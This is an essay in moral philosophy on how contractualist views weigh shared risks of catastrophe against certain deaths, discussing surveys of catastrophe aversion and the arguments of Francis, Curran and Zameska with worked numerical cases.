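Many people might expect the public to be more alarmed by a shared defect than by scattered deaths, and to want the government to work harder to prevent it. Economists call this attitude catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich 2016) defines it as a preference, among options with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. A catastrophe-averse person would therefore prefer Wheel to Guns and Guns to Gas. Ex Post Discounting ranks them in the opposite order.

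Rheinberger and Treich review surveys in which people make choices on behalf of society, and find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In one survey, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20 per cent said the single accident would be worse, and 67 per cent said the separate accidents would be. In a Swedish survey about traffic safety, members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents that kill one person to preventing rare accidents that kill many. Public administrators in the same study had no clear preference.

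Other studies have found contrary evidence. Twenty-two senior French officials showed strong catastrophe aversion, and so did people who answered questions about nuclear accidents. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) asked university students to judge as impartial spectators and found that they were averse to risk when other people's health was at stake.

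Two studies tested a choice close to the one between Wheel and Guns. Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person in a group of 100 to save the other 99, or let all 100 face independent 1 per cent risks of death. Of their 118 participants, 100 chose the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of their 53 participants chose the independent risks, as an ex post contractualist would.

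Some of the evidence for accepting catastrophes may instead be evidence that people like to share risks equally. Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among a hundred islanders. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each with a 10 per cent risk of death, whereas giving it all to the fifty northerners would leave them with 5 per cent and the southerners with 15 per cent. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, although this makes the possible death tolls very slightly more spread out. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that equalising independent risks always has this effect. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) works out when something similar holds for correlated risks. Wheel, Guns and Gas give everyone the same risk, so a liking for equal risks can't help us choose between them.

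People may also prefer a shared risk because of what happens to the survivors. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's risk is 25 per cent whether they travel together or separately. If they take separate planes, one of them will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, none of them will have to live without the others. This is a good reason to share some risks, and a contractualist can count it because grief is a burden on particular people. But it would justify only a modest difference between Wheel and Gas, not one as large as the difference between 10,000 and 0.00025.

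Even people who prefer many deaths in one accident to the same number of separate deaths seem to give additional deaths considerable weight. From choices about road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that people treat *d* deaths in one accident as about as bad as *d* to the power of 0.84 separate deaths. If this held for larger accidents, people would treat a hundred deaths in one accident as about as bad as 48 separate deaths. On the ex post view, the strongest complaint is the same whether an accident kills one person or a hundred, provided the two accidents are equally likely.

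Cass Sunstein argues for the opposite priority. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths and the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, and he would deal with the threat to 200 million first. The strongest complaints are 0.01, 5,000 and 10,000 respectively, so an ex post contractualist would deal with that threat last. Sunstein's reason is that losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Contractualists can count this additional harm only as a burden on individual survivors, whose complaints they must also discount to a millionth of their full strength.

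We can't learn from these surveys which priority is right. Their participants make imaginary choices, usually about fewer than a thousand lives, and the wording can change their answers. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, 72 per cent chose to save 200 of 600 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same options by the number of people who would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. People may also find it hard to grasp how much worse a thousand deaths are than a hundred. That would explain why they accept large accidents, but it wouldn't justify their doing so.

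Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, objects that most of this research measures what people prefer rather than what they think is morally required. In one of his cases, a toxic gas threatens fifty people on a factory floor. If you disperse it, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die and a 90 per cent chance that nobody will. If you concentrate it, it will kill exactly five people, chosen by lottery. In another version, dispersing the gas carries a 90 per cent chance that everyone will die, and concentrating it is certain to kill 45. Ex Post Discounting requires you to disperse the gas in both versions, while equal treatment permits either choice.

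Participants could say that they had to disperse the gas, that they had to concentrate it, or that they could do either. The fewest said that they had to concentrate it. But only 103 people gave usable answers to this case, and the results were statistically compatible with an even three-way split. About half of all participants in the study failed an attention check. Yeo adds that people might judge differently if the chance of disaster were far below 10 per cent and the number of possible deaths were very large.

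## A few certain deaths against a small shared risk to many

Bob Johnson will lose a leg if the government protects California from the gas, but he will live. Francis asks what we should do if protecting the larger group would mean certain deaths instead of a lost leg. In his case Deaths vs Risks of Death, a hundred Texans will die unless you save them. There is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that something will kill all eight million New Yorkers together. You know everyone by name, and you can save the Texans or remove the threat to New York, but not both.

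Removing the threat saves 800 lives in expectation (8,000,000 × 1/10,000), eight times as many as saving the hundred Texans. But the threat would almost certainly never have killed anyone, so removing it will almost certainly save nobody, while the Texans die. Governments face a similar but less clear-cut choice when they divide a budget between treating patients and preparing for a pandemic that will probably not come.

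### Why both standard views favour the Texans

If death counts as a harm of 10,000, each Texan has a complaint of 10,000 against being left to die. Each New Yorker's complaint is 1 on the ex ante view. It is also 1 on the ex post view, because the New Yorkers share a single risk, as the Californians do in Gas. On both views, you should save the Texans.

The usual versions of partial aggregation do not reverse this, even though the New Yorkers' complaints add up to 8,000,000 and the Texans' to only 1,000,000. On these versions, a complaint of 1 is too weak to be relevant to a complaint of 10,000, whether the weaker complaint concerns a headache or a small risk of death.

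The two views would disagree if the New Yorkers' risks were independent. About 800 of them would then almost certainly die, so an ex post contractualist who lets numbers matter would save New York, while an ex ante contractualist would still save the Texans. Francis thinks both views are mistaken, and that correcting them leads us to save New York in the original case too.

### Eight hundred unknown victims

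Francis's objection to the ex ante view starts from a case in which an indeterministic lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save those 800, whoever they turn out to be, or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a complaint of 1 and Ted has a complaint of 10,000, so on the ex ante view you should save Ted. Francis allows that it may matter somewhat that Ted is doomed while each New Yorker has an excellent chance of surviving, but he denies that it could matter enough to justify saving one life instead of 800.

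We can make the numbers as lopsided as we like. In another of his cases, a lottery will kill a trillion of the quintillion people who live in Andromeda unless we let Ted lose his left hand. Each Andromedan has a one in a million risk of death, and so a complaint of 0.01. If that is too slight to count against the loss of a hand, the ex ante view implies that we should save Ted's hand and let the trillion die.

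Steuwer accepts verdicts of this kind when the chances are objective. One of his reasons is that anyone who always prefers to save more unknown people ends up with circular preferences, as in his example of the vaccine, the limp and Bob's leg. Francis answers that partial aggregation produces such circles even when nothing is uncertain, so they can't count against his verdict in particular. Steuwer also charges that critics who count 800 deaths are already assuming the ex post view. Francis replies that it is true both that eight million people face a small risk and that 800 people will die. That is right, but Steuwer can accept both facts and still ask which of them someone could cite in a complaint. The objection therefore rests mainly on how implausible the verdict is, which seems enough in the case of a trillion deaths against one hand.

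### Three lotteries

The ex post view implies that we should save the 800, but Francis thinks it gives up respect for separate persons to get this result. He states what that respect requires in two principles, using "claim" for what other contractualists call a complaint. *Only Individuals Have Claims* means that every complaint must belong to a particular person, not to a compound of several people. The *Individualist Restriction on Claims* means that neither the strength nor the relevance of a complaint may depend on whether we could satisfy other complaints along with it, or on how many equally strong complaints oppose it, as long as at least one does.

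This restriction is much weaker than Scanlon's. It allows us to add complaints together once we have decided how strong and relevant each one is, so even a utilitarian could accept it.

Francis then compares three lotteries, each with a hundred million tickets. Whoever holds the winning ticket dies. In each case you can either stop the lottery or save ninety-nine million other people from a broken finger.

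| | Who holds tickets | Each entrant's risk | Chance that anyone dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair Lottery | 99 million people, one ticket each | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Unfair Lottery | Ted, with 99 million tickets | 99% | 99% |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Bill, with one ticket | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

The argument runs as follows:

1. In the Unfair Lottery, Ted is almost certain to die, so the broken fingers are irrelevant and you must stop the lottery.
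2. An ex post contractualist treats the Fair Lottery in the same way, because somebody is just as likely to die, so the fingers are irrelevant there too.
3. In the Single-Person Fair Lottery, you may save the fingers, so they are relevant. Otherwise we could not drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, since every car journey puts pedestrians at some small risk.
4. Bill's risk is the same in the Fair Lottery as when he enters alone. The only difference is that millions of other people have complaints as strong as his.
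5. By the Individualist Restriction, those extra complaints cannot make the fingers irrelevant, so the second and third steps cannot both be true.

Francis presents this as a more precise form of Frick's objection that the ex post view implicitly adds people's complaints together. Unlike the argument about Clara, it does not rely on the questionable assumption that people who would all welcome a risk have no complaint against it, because nobody in the Fair Lottery gains anything by taking part.

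An ex post contractualist might try judging relevance separately for each possible result of the draw, ignoring the broken fingers if somebody holds the winning ticket and counting them if nobody does, then weighting each result by its probability. But if Ted holds ninety-nine million tickets, nobody dies in 1 per cent of draws. With a broken finger valued at 200, the fingers in those draws contribute 0.01 × 99,000,000 × 200, or 198 million, against 9,900 for Ted's probable death. We would have to save the fingers even though this left Ted with a 99 per cent chance of dying.

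A more natural reply, which Francis finds in Otsuka, is that whoever will die in the Fair Lottery has the strong complaint, and that person is as real as anyone else. Suppose this is Bill. Francis asks whether Bill would also have a strong complaint if he held the same winning ticket and nobody else had entered. If he would, our duties depend on the result of a draw we can't foresee, and the theory can't guide us. If he would not, the strength of his complaint depends on whether other people are at risk too, which the restriction forbids.

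Francis rejects the suggestion that, because the draw is indeterministic, it is settled that someone has the strong complaint but not who has it. When Bill enters alone, it is settled that his complaint is weak. By the restriction, this is also settled when the others join him. The same is true of every other entrant, so it is settled that nobody has a strong complaint.

This leaves ex post contractualists the option of rejecting the restriction. Francis thinks that would be a serious loss, because the restriction seems to explain why headaches can't outweigh a death: a headache does not become a more serious complaint when other people have headaches too. He invites ex post contractualists to find another explanation, and Otsuka's defence of the victim in Dust already relied on one. However many people have headaches, nobody suffers more than a headache, whereas in the Fair Lottery somebody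 will very probably lose a life. Francis has therefore shown that ex post contractualists can't assess entrants strictly one by one, but they still have a reason to distinguish deaths from headaches.

### From the lottery to the shared risk

None of this yet helps the New Yorkers in Deaths vs Risks of Death. They all live or die together, so the ex post contractualist can attach each complaint of 1 to a named person without breaking either principle. Francis needs a further argument to show that these complaints count.

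He begins with the lottery that kills 800 New Yorkers. He says we should save them instead of Ted because their complaints are relevant to Ted's. By the Individualist Restriction, each New Yorker's complaint would remain relevant if nobody else had entered the lottery. It would also remain relevant if we linked everyone's risks so that all eight million died or none did, since each person's risk would still be one in ten thousand. So small risks of death are relevant to certain death, and the New Yorkers outweigh the Texans.

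An ex post contractualist can agree that we should save the 800 and still reject the argument. On her view, their complaints are relevant because 800 people will die, and that reason no longer applies when we link the risks. An ex ante contractualist such as Frick can say that we save the 800 for the sake of people's overall well-being, not because of anyone's complaint. The argument therefore persuades only those who already accept the restriction and think complaints explain why we should save the 800.

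Francis offers some independent support. Some partial aggregationists think a complaint is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to mention it to the person with the stronger complaint. It would be disrespectful to tell the Texans that you let them die to prevent headaches, but it does not seem disrespectful to tell them that you did it to protect eight million people from a small risk of death, even if that was the wrong decision.

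### Three meanings of strength

If a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death is relevant to certain death, it may seem strong enough to make a broken finger irrelevant. We would then be back to leaving people with broken fingers at home. Francis avoids this by separating three things that "strength" can mean:

- *Aggregative strength* is how much a complaint adds to the total for its side.
- *Relevance-retaining strength* is a complaint's ability to stay relevant when it competes with a graver one.
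- *Irrelevance-making strength* is its ability to make slighter complaints irrelevant.

Partial aggregationists usually assume that a claim's aggregative, irrelevance-making and relevance-retaining strengths are the same. On Francis's view, which he calls *Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance*, the first two depend on a person's expected loss, while relevance-retaining strength depends on the worst harm that person might suffer, however unlikely.

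| | Each New Yorker | Each Texan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance-retaining strength | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Irrelevance-making strength | 1 | 10,000 |
| Aggregative strength | 1 | 10,000 |
| Number of people | 8,000,000 | 100 |
| Total for the group | 8,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

To apply the view, we first compare a New Yorker's relevance-retaining strength with a Texan's irrelevance-making strength. Both are 10,000, so the New Yorkers' complaints are relevant. The Texans' complaints are relevant too, because the New Yorkers have an irrelevance-making strength of only 1. We then add up the aggregative strengths, which favor New York by eight to one, so we save New York. If fewer than a million New Yorkers faced the same risk, we would save the Texans.

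The view also treats the lotteries differently. Ted's 99 per cent risk of death has an irrelevance-making strength of 9,900, so a broken finger, at 200, is too slight to count against it. When ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each, no one's risk has an irrelevance-making strength above 0.0001, so the broken fingers count and easily outweigh the risk of death.

Each number in this procedure depends on only one person's prospects, so the verdict is the same whether or not people's risks are linked. In Wheel, Guns and Gas, the Californians' complaints add up to 10,000 and are relevant to Bob's, so the government must choose Florida. Francis agrees with the utilitarian in all three cases but still holds that Jones's pain takes priority over the football fans' annoyance.

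But the definition of relevance-retaining strength has a gap that Francis doesn't discuss. Suppose that the shock of losing the picture gives each of the five million fans a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal heart attack. The worst that might happen to a fan is now death, so every fan's complaint is relevant to Jones's. Each complaint also has an aggregative strength of about 1, almost all of which comes from annoyance. The total is again 5,000,000, so Jones is not rescued. Francis could repair this by dividing each complaint into parts and testing each harm's relevance separately. The annoyance would then not count, and the risk of heart attacks would add only 0.05 to the total.

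The repair doesn't help with Steuwer's ambulance example, where the tiny risk to someone on the road would still determine which of two dying people we save. Francis could set a minimum below which risks don't count, but he would have to explain why a risk of one in ten thousand is above it.

### Migraines against an unknown death

Francis answers two objections. The first, from Horton, concerns trivial harms. Suppose we can either save one Californian, who will otherwise be picked at random and killed, or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. No Californian's small risk of death can make the migraines irrelevant, so Francis's view implies that we should spare the Texans their migraines if there are enough of them. Yet if we knew who would die, his view implies that no number of migraines could outweigh the death. Horton finds this combination bizarre and thinks it undermines the conviction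 that led people to partial aggregation.

Francis replies that a particular person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint, and that nobody has such a complaint when the victim could be anyone. He also thinks our intuitions about the two cases differ, and uses in-flight entertainment as an example. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. Makers of in-flight entertainment systems account for roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, their products cause roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that we must stop making them. An obligation to stop would be much more plausible if the factories instead leaked a chemical that killed several known people with a rare allergy every year.

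The two versions differ in too many ways to settle the matter. In the chemical leak, the victims are known and each death has a single, traceable cause, whereas pollution deaths come from many sources. A fairer test would keep the leak and remove only our knowledge of who has the allergy. That case would be very close to Dust. If the alternative to the dust were a migraine for enough Texans, Francis would have to release it, although it is certain to kill someone, but he would have to change his mind if a clerk found the victim's name. Otsuka set out to avoid this result, and the entertainment example doesn't make it much easier to accept.

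Francis recognises that some readers will not accept this conclusion. He says they should then reject the Individualist Restriction, along with the usual explanation of why we may not simply add everyone's harms together.

### Clark Kent and Bruce Wayne

The other objection is close to Mahtani's point that people's prospects vary with how we refer to them. Suppose a virus has infected a whole city, and you can either save Superman, whom it will otherwise kill, or treat everyone else, whom it will otherwise seriously injure. You know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, but not which. Suppose each injury gives rise to a complaint of 900, and complaints less than a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing one are irrelevant. If we describe the victim as Superman, his complaint of 10,000 makes the injuries irrelevant, so you must save him. If we use ordinary names, Clark and Bruce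 each have a 50 per cent risk of death. Their complaints then each have an irrelevance-making strength of about 5,000, so the injuries count, and with enough people you must treat the rest of the city.

Francis has no general solution, but he proposes a *Coherence Requirement* for cases in which everyone has the same information. We must pick out each person at risk exactly once, and each complaint must match that person's own estimate of the danger. This excludes ranked positions such as "the worst-off New Yorker" whenever the person in that position does not face the risk we attach to it. The requirement does not cover the Superman case, because Superman knows who he is.

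The answer is adequate for Deaths vs Risks of Death, where everyone can agree about the odds, but it assumes too much as a reply to the ex post view. Francis defends the requirement by saying that respect for separate persons means considering a choice from each person's point of view. But the victim of a lottery sees the choice very differently afterwards, and Francis acknowledges in a note that this defence doesn't settle *when* we should assess people's complaints.

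The proposal is also still a working paper, which Francis released in October 2024. In June 2026, his page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, listed no journal for it.

### Counting expected victims

Otsuka may agree with Francis about New York. Otsuka suggests that, in the cases he discusses, all that matters is the expected number of people who would suffer a given harm under each option. That number is 800 if you save the Texans and 100 if you save New York. Francis says only that Otsuka *might* save New York, because none of Otsuka's cases involves just a small chance that anyone will be harmed.

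The suggestion is difficult to combine with Otsuka's rule that we should discount a complaint by the chance that nobody suffers the harm. If we apply that rule first, the complaints are 1 and 10,000, and we never compare the expected numbers. If we compare the expected numbers from the start, New York wins, but the chance that nobody will be harmed no longer matters. Otsuka could limit the second method to choices with the same harm on both sides. It would then settle Deaths vs Risks of Death without letting annoyance outweigh pain, but it would not settle Gas, where the government compares deaths with the loss of a leg.

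Otsuka pointed out to Francis that even someone who never adds up complaints might defend a *policy* of saving the greater expected number. Taurek and Reibetanz suggested something similar. Suppose a government chooses its policy before anyone knows who will be in which group, and each of the 8,000,100 people is equally likely to end up in any position. Under a policy of saving the people who are certain to die, each person's risk of death is about one in 10,000. Under a policy of saving the greater expected number, it is about one in 80,000. Everyone has reason to prefer the second policy, without adding one person's risk to another's.

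Once the Texans fall ill, the policy is no longer in their interest, and you know who they are. The policy then fails Frick's Decomposition Test, because at the last step a hundred people with complaints of 10,000 lose to people with complaints of 1. The defence works only if people's earlier interest in the policy still binds them. An ex post contractualist denies this when she refuses to let the parents' agreement settle the vaccine case. The defence is even weaker for people who were never likely to benefit, such as Texans who already knew they had a rare disease.

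### Curran's philanthropist

Emma Curran also thinks that the standard views give little weight to shared risks, but she draws a different lesson. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) and a revised version, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), she argues that people who are sceptical about adding up complaints should also be sceptical about *longtermism*, the view that we should often give priority to improving the prospects of people in the very far future because there may be so many of them.

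In her main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security in a country of a hundred million people. The people there face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes. His donation would halve that risk, saving fifty lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

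If the hundred million risks were independent, the donation would reduce the expected number of deaths from 100 to 50. An ex post contractualist could then point to people whom Arthur would save. The worst-off person would not be among them, since somebody would almost certainly die either way. But the donation would reduce the chance that at least seventy-five people die from more than 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent, so whoever is seventy-fifth worst off has an almost full complaint if Arthur refuses to donate.

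Because the risk is shared, there is no possible outcome in which fifty or a hundred people die. The donation changes the probability of the disaster by only five in ten million, so each person's complaint is 10,000 × 0.0000005, or 0.005, while each patient's is nearly 10,000. Curran concludes that a contractualist of either kind must treat the patients.

She thinks a partial aggregationist must agree, even though the hundred million complaints add up to 500,000 and the patients' to only 100,000. To decide whether the slighter complaints are relevant, she adapts an idea of Alex Voorhoeve's into what she calls the *Sacrifice Test*. A complaint is relevant to a graver one only if someone would be allowed to protect himself from the slighter harm instead of saving another person from the graver one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He is obliged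 to cross and help her, even at a tiny risk of death. So a tiny risk of death fails the test when compared with an almost certain death.

The test alone doesn't explain why independent and shared risks differ, because Harry would have to accept the same tiny risk whether or not it was linked to anyone else's. For Curran, the cases differ in what Arthur can say to the patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that about fifty other people would have died if he had treated them. When the risk is shared, he is almost certain that nobody else would have died. In the 2022 version, Curran explicitly rejects Steuwer's Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss for this reason. She thinks an expected number of deaths matters only insofar as it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen.

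This is a better defence of leniency than pointing to the discounting rule, because it concerns the justification Arthur owes to particular people. Yet he could also tell the patients that he was protecting a hundred million people from a small chance of death. Francis thinks saying this would not be disrespectful, while Curran thinks it might well be, and both rely on little more than intuition.

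### Future people and people alive now

Curran's conclusion about longtermism depends on the claim that we can't predict or control the far future well enough to change anyone's prospects there by more than a tiny amount. She makes exceptions for more reliable measures, such as leaving money in trust. She also sets aside whether our choices will determine who exists, and grants future people the same kinds of complaints as everyone else. She says their complaints are weak because we can do so little for them, not because they live later.

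The contractualist discounts a shared risk even when the people at risk are already alive, as they are in Arthur's case. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* adds a case in which a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or treat one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident's complaint is only 5, so the contractualist must treat Donald, which Curran calls "a hard bullet" to bite.

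We may be able to reduce the risk by more for people alive now. If the volcano had a 30 per cent chance of erupting and we could remove the danger completely, each resident would have a complaint of 3,000. A partial aggregationist could add these complaints together, weigh them against Donald's, and protect the city. A contractualist who never adds up complaints would still treat Donald at any risk below certainty.

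Curran tries to soften the verdict by assessing whole programmes of protection instead of single projects. If a government protects many cities from separate volcanoes, it can expect to save one of them eventually. With a 0.05 per cent risk each time, it would need about 9,200 projects to have a 99 per cent chance of preventing deaths from at least one eruption. The strongest complaint against abandoning the programme would then have a strength of 9,900, close to that of each patient the government fails to treat. Projects like Arthur's would have to number about 9.2 million, so Curran doubts that the same defence could work for longtermism.

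She raises two problems with this defence herself. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems worth having, but its beneficiaries' complaints are clearly weaker than a dying patient's unless we allow partial aggregation. A useless project could also count as justified just because someone had added it to a useful programme. And the argument does not help justify protecting a city that faces only one volcano unless we assess its protection together with everyone else's.

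Her other suggestion is to look at a longer period. Earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work reliably when disaster strikes, so over enough time we can expect them to save someone. But if the volcano's 0.05 per cent chance is an annual one, the chance of an eruption in the next eighty years is still only about 4 per cent. Over a thousand years it is about 39 per cent, but nearly all the people the plan might save in that time are not yet born. Looking at a longer period therefore makes the project easier to justify mainly because it brings in future people, and does much less to justify the project to current residents.

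### Replies to Curran

Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that a partial aggregationist could decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. Each person in Arthur's country might die, so their complaints would be relevant to the patients', and they would still add up to 500,000 after discounting. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers a great deal of time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compare the undiscounted harms, the islander's possible death makes the passengers' convenience irrelevant, so it would always be wrong to impose even the smallest risk of death for the sake of convenience.

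Francis offers a way to avoid this, although he mentions Curran's argument only in a note. Curran assumes that a complaint which can stay relevant to a grave harm can also make slight harms irrelevant. On Francis's view, the islander's small risk has great relevance-retaining strength but hardly any irrelevance-making strength, so the passengers' convenience counts. On this view, Arthur should fund the research and the new flight path may go ahead. Curran does not discuss this distinction in her revised article.

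An ex post contractualist could adopt Francis's distinction between the three kinds of strength without accepting the rest of the view. She would attach each kind to ranked positions, and discount irrelevance-making and aggregative strength by the chance that whoever fills the position survives. Linking people's risks doesn't change the total across all the positions, so she would save New York, and would not protect Bob's leg in either Wheel or Gas. But linking the risks would still matter when the alternative was a trivial harm, because the victim in Wheel has enough irrelevance-making strength to defeat the claims of any number of annoyed football fans, and nobody in Gas does.

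Curran ends both versions of her paper by wondering whether any moral theory can consistently let us protect people from unlikely catastrophes and also forbid us to let a man die so that a trainload of passengers can arrive on time. Francis's view does both, provided we know who the man is. If a lottery were going to choose him from a large enough population, the view could permit us to let him die so that the passengers arrive on time.

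The leniency that Francis removes also has something in its favor. Curran points out that ex post contractualism resists *Pascal's Mugging*, in which someone makes an outlandish promise or threat with stakes so large that even a minute chance of its being true dominates every calculation. On Francis's view, a one-in-a-trillion chance that a quadrillion people will die counts as a thousand deaths, and you would have to let the hundred Texans die to eliminate that risk. On the ex post view, the strongest complaint against ignoring the risk is 0.00000001, however many people might die.

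## Whether a complaint needs an actual person behind it

In Gas and in Deaths vs Risks of Death, everyone at risk certainly exists, and we are unsure only whether they will die. Zameska thinks it makes a moral difference if we are also unsure whether there is anyone to harm. On this basis he rejects Steuwer's principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, asking to whom a contractualist owes a justification rather than how many people might die.

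### Gun and Box

Suppose you have to do one of two things. In *Gun*, you point a revolver at the person in front of you and pull the trigger once. One of its six chambers holds a bullet, and somebody has already spun the cylinder. In *Box*, you press a button that destroys an opaque box and anyone inside it. The chance that someone is inside is one in six.

Either way, there is a one-in-six chance that you will kill exactly one person. Anyone who accepts equal treatment will think neither option is better and might toss a coin. But Zameska thinks you must destroy the box.

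Zameska starts from the purpose of Scanlon's standpoints. Because we rarely know much about the particular people our actions will affect, we consider the reasons anyone in a certain position would have. In his view, standpoints only help us think about real people we can't identify, and have no moral importance of their own. He therefore holds that we should ignore a standpoint if we are certain nobody occupies it.

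He calls a standpoint *definite* if we are certain that at least one actual person occupies it, and *indefinite* if we don't know whether anyone does. The person facing the revolver has a definite standpoint, while the standpoint of the person in the box is indefinite. Zameska then considers what you could justify if the box were full and if it were empty:

1. If the box is full, there are two people who can each object "I will die". Their objections are equally strong, so you may choose either option.
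2. If the box is empty, destroying it harms nobody and is clearly justifiable.
3. If the box is empty and you fire the revolver, you endanger a real person for the sake of nobody. You can't justify this to her by citing the objection of the person in the box, because there is no such person.
4. So destroying the box is justifiable in both cases, while firing is justifiable only if the box is full.
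5. Since you don't know which case you are in, you should choose the option that is certain to be justifiable.

The third step uses a dilemma from Michael Gibb. If firing were justifiable even though the box was empty, either the justification would have nothing to do with our relationships to other people, or we would have a moral relationship with the standpoint itself. Contractualists can't accept the first option, and the second is hard to make sense of.

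Zameska admits that destroying the box does not necessarily minimise the risk of harm. He distinguishes *outcome risk*, uncertainty about what will happen to someone, from *justificatory risk*, the risk of acting in a way that we can't justify at all. Both options carry an outcome risk, but he thinks only firing carries a justificatory risk, and that contractualists should treat justificatory risk as more serious.

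### Looking inside the chamber

The argument covers what is in the box but not what is in the revolver. If we include both and assume they are independent, there are four possibilities.

| | Probability | If you fire | If you destroy the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box full, chamber loaded | 1/36 | One person dies | One person dies |
| Box full, chamber empty | 5/36 | Nobody dies | One person dies |
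| Box empty, chamber loaded | 5/36 | One person dies | Nobody dies |
| Box empty, chamber empty | 25/36 | Nobody dies | Nobody dies |

The two options are now symmetrical, since each has a 5/36 chance of killing someone when the other would have harmed nobody. If the box is full and the chamber is empty, destroying the box kills a person to protect someone who was in no danger, which seems hard to justify to the person inside.

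Zameska could answer that the person facing the revolver exists whether or not the chamber is loaded, so there is always someone you owe a justification. But if the chamber is empty, that person can't truthfully say "I will die". They could complain about having been put in danger, which Suikkanen would count as a complaint even though they come to no harm. But this complaint seems weaker than that of someone who dies.

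The first step has a related problem. Suppose you hear a cough and know the box is full. If you destroy the box, you will certainly kill the person inside, whereas if you fire the revolver, there is a one-in-six chance that someone will die. Almost everyone would say that you must fire. Zameska says you may do either, because he compares one death with another without discounting either for its improbability. On the scale used so far, where death counts as 10,000, discounting would give the person in the box a complaint of 10,000 and the person facing the revolver one of about 1,667. You would then have to fire whenever the box was full, so destroying it would no longer be guaranteed to be justifiable. Zameska's case against equal treatment therefore depends on never discounting a complaint for the improbability of the harm.

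### An indeterministic revolver

Zameska argues that his distinction differs from the one between objective and epistemic risk, because Gun and Box are alike in that respect. When you decide, the bullet is already in one of the chambers and the box is already full or empty, so the risk in both cases comes only from your ignorance. Before anyone spun the cylinder or filled the box, both outcomes were matters of chance. For the same reason, he thinks Steuwer's contrast between doomed and luckless victims doesn't separate the two cases.

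To show that his distinction differs from the one between doomed and luckless victims, Zameska connects the trigger to a quantum randomizer that gives the revolver a one-in-six chance of firing. Anyone it killed would be luckless, not doomed, but he would still have you destroy the box because the person facing the revolver certainly exists. He also denies that he objects only to concentrating risk on one person. He would rather impose a high risk on a single person who may not exist than a low risk on each of many people who do.

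These cases do show that the distinction is separate. The randomizer also blocks the objection about the chamber, since there is no fact beforehand about whether the revolver will fire. But the verdict becomes harder to accept. If the box is full, firing leaves a genuine five-in-six chance that both people will survive, while destroying the box leaves no such chance. Someone who agrees with Steuwer that dooming a person is especially bad would worry more about whoever might be in the box.

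### A hundred people in the box

In Box (Massive), there is a one-in-six chance that the box contains a hundred people. Destroying it would kill about 17 people in expectation, while firing the revolver would kill about 0.17. But each of the hundred has an indefinite standpoint, so it seems Zameska must still say you should destroy the box. He concedes that this looks extremely implausible.

He correctly replies that equal treatment does not apply here, because the expected numbers of deaths are different, so the case can't show that the principle is right. He adds that contractualists have always had trouble when one person's complaint competes with many equally strong ones. They have suggested using numbers to break ties, or holding a weighted lottery that gives the larger group a better chance.

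This is less convincing, because those suggestions are for tied complaints. In Box (Massive), the priority for definite standpoints breaks the tie in favour of the one person before anyone counts the hundred. Zameska could weigh numbers against this priority, since he calls it decisive only when nothing else separates the two sides, but he doesn't say how much they would count. He allows that people who can't accept the result might treat his argument as an objection to contractualism itself.

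### Principles and acts

Scanlon's test applies to principles, so we should perhaps imagine that many people face the choice between Gun and Box. We can then compare a principle of tossing a coin with a principle of always destroying the box. Both lead to the same number of deaths in the long run, so it might seem that neither is easier to reject.

Zameska replies that a good principle should also direct people to acts that they can justify to whoever is in front of them. He says that people who always destroy the box never act unjustifiably, whereas people who toss a coin will sometimes fire when the box is empty. He puts this at about one case in six, but it should be five in twelve, because the box is empty five times out of six and the coin then selects the revolver half the time. This error doesn't affect his argument. His argument does depend on the word "never", however, and in five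 cases out of 36, people who always destroy the box will kill someone to protect a person whom the revolver would not have harmed.

Assessing principles instead of single choices also makes it more certain that there is a person in a box. In a single choice, the box is probably empty. Across 26 independent choices, the chance that at least one box is full is above 99 per cent, so the principle almost certainly affects somebody who fits the description "a person in a box". *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) points out that contractualists generally rely on reasons of this kind, since the reasons behind a principle apply in only some of the cases it covers. The article regards this as a problem, because such principles seem to apply more widely than the reasons for them. Zameska has a similar worry, and says that a principle's good results elsewhere do not justify an act to the person it affects.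 This objection works only if contractualists must test each act as well as the principle behind it. He says his result would be significant even if his argument works only for act contractualism.

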